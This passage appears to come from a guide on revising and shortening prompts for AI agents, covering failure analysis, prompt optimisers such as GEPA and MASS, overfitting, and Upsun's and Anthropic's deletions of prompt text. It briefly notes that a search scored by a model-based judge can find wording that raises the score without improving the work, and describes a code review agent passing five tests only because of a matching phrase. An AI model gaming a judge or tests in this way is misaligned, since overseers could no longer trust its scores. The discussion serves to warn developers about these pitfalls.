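After sorting the failures by cause, a developer can use them to revise the prompt, and a model can do part of this work. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with a strong "teacher" orchestrator whose runs later became training data for a smaller one. GPT-4o sorted the teacher's failed runs into four causes: lost information, combining results too early, a wrong answer format, and badly chosen limits for a delegated task. For each frequent cause, the researchers added one short constraint to the teacher's system message, worded to apply to any task. They did this three times.

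A constraint to prevent lost information might be "Include every restriction from the user's request in each delegation message." A rule that named the payments folder would fix that one failure but wouldn't help with the next project.

Cui and colleagues concluded that no addition to the prompt could fix the failures that remained after three rounds, and used those tasks for reinforcement learning instead. They first let other, stronger models try, which reduced the pool of unsolved tasks from 4,549 to 2,976, so about a third were solvable with a different model or more attempts. The procedure is sensible, but the paper doesn't show how well it works because it doesn't report how many failures the added constraints removed.

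Prompt optimisers automate more of the cycle. GEPA, from 2025, has a model read traces, suggest a revised prompt and test it. It keeps versions that do best on at least some tasks, so a prompt with a useful idea can be kept even if its average score is mediocre. MASS, from the same year, first improves the prompts of individual agents, then searches for a good arrangement of agents, and finally adjusts the prompts for that arrangement.

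Any search of this kind can overfit by finding a prompt that suits the test cases but not the work in general. Luck alone can produce this result. If 20 prompts all had a true success rate of 80 percent and each ran once on 25 tasks, the best would typically solve 23 or 24 of them, assuming the results were independent. That is a success rate of more than 90 percent, but the same prompt would average 80 percent on new tasks. The developer should therefore keep some tasks out of the search and use them only to compare the final candidate with the original prompt. If the score comes from a model-based judge, the search may also find wording that raises the score without improving the work.

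Overfitting also happens without an optimiser. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes a case involving the prompt of a code review agent. Whenever a test failed, the developers asked a model for a fix, and the fix looked general enough to accept. After some months, the prompt contained a phrase that happened to match five test cases, which is why the agent passed them.

### Deleting rules as a test

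Upsun, a cloud company, found those five cases when it tried to shorten the prompt. It removed about 80 percent of the text and all four subagents, which had reviewed the same code from different angles, such as security and correctness. In the main tests, on Claude Opus 5, quality did not change. The cost per review more than halved, and reviews arrived about 25 percent sooner. The cost of a pass over the 25 test cases fell from about $20 to about $7.

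The idea came from *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar. Anthropic had removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In records of its own staff's use, it had found requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the contradiction took effort.

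Anthropic didn't delete all of that text. It moved the instructions for verification and code review into on-demand skills, left instructions about tools to the tool descriptions, and replaced detailed rules about comments with a general one to match the surrounding code. The result shows that the model doesn't always need all those instructions in its context, but not that 80 percent of them were useless.

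Upsun's test also changed two things at once, shortening the text and removing the four subagents. Each subagent had reread the same files, so removing them probably accounts for much of the saving. To isolate the effect of the shorter text, Upsun would have to test it with the four subagents still in place.

The small number of cases limits the evidence on quality. Even if none of 25 cases gets worse, the true share that would get worse could be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a drop of five percentage points from a success rate of 80 percent, a developer would need about 790 independent runs per prompt, or about 250 paired tasks if one in ten changes result. Upsun also removed the five cases after the shorter prompt had failed them. Its explanation for those failures is plausible, but dropping cases that one prompt fails favours that prompt. New cases that had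 influenced neither prompt would have been a fairer test.

A deletion can also look harmless because no test case depends on the rule. If a developer deleted line 6 from the dependency example and tested the new prompt only on repositories where no upgrade touches the payments folder, every score would stay the same. The prompt would then fail the first time an upgrade required a change there. Before deleting a constraint, the developer should add a test case in which breaking it is the easiest way to finish the task.

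The rules most likely to be safe to delete are those the model can work out without being told. A capable model can tell from the surrounding code how many comments to write, but it needs a rule to know that the payments folder is off limits. Narrow rules that someone added after a single failure are also good candidates for deletion. Upsun's performance agent once found a real problem and then discarded it because it followed a rule written for an unrelated case.

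The right prompt length also depends on the model. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* advises developers to add rules gradually, since instructions that were necessary half a year ago may no longer be. A developer who moves to a cheaper model may need to add instructions that the previous model didn't need. Anthropic says it had accepted strict rules that were sometimes wrong because older models often wrote incorrect comments without them. A developer who keeps deleted lines with the test cases that once justified them can easily check whether a new model needs any of them back.
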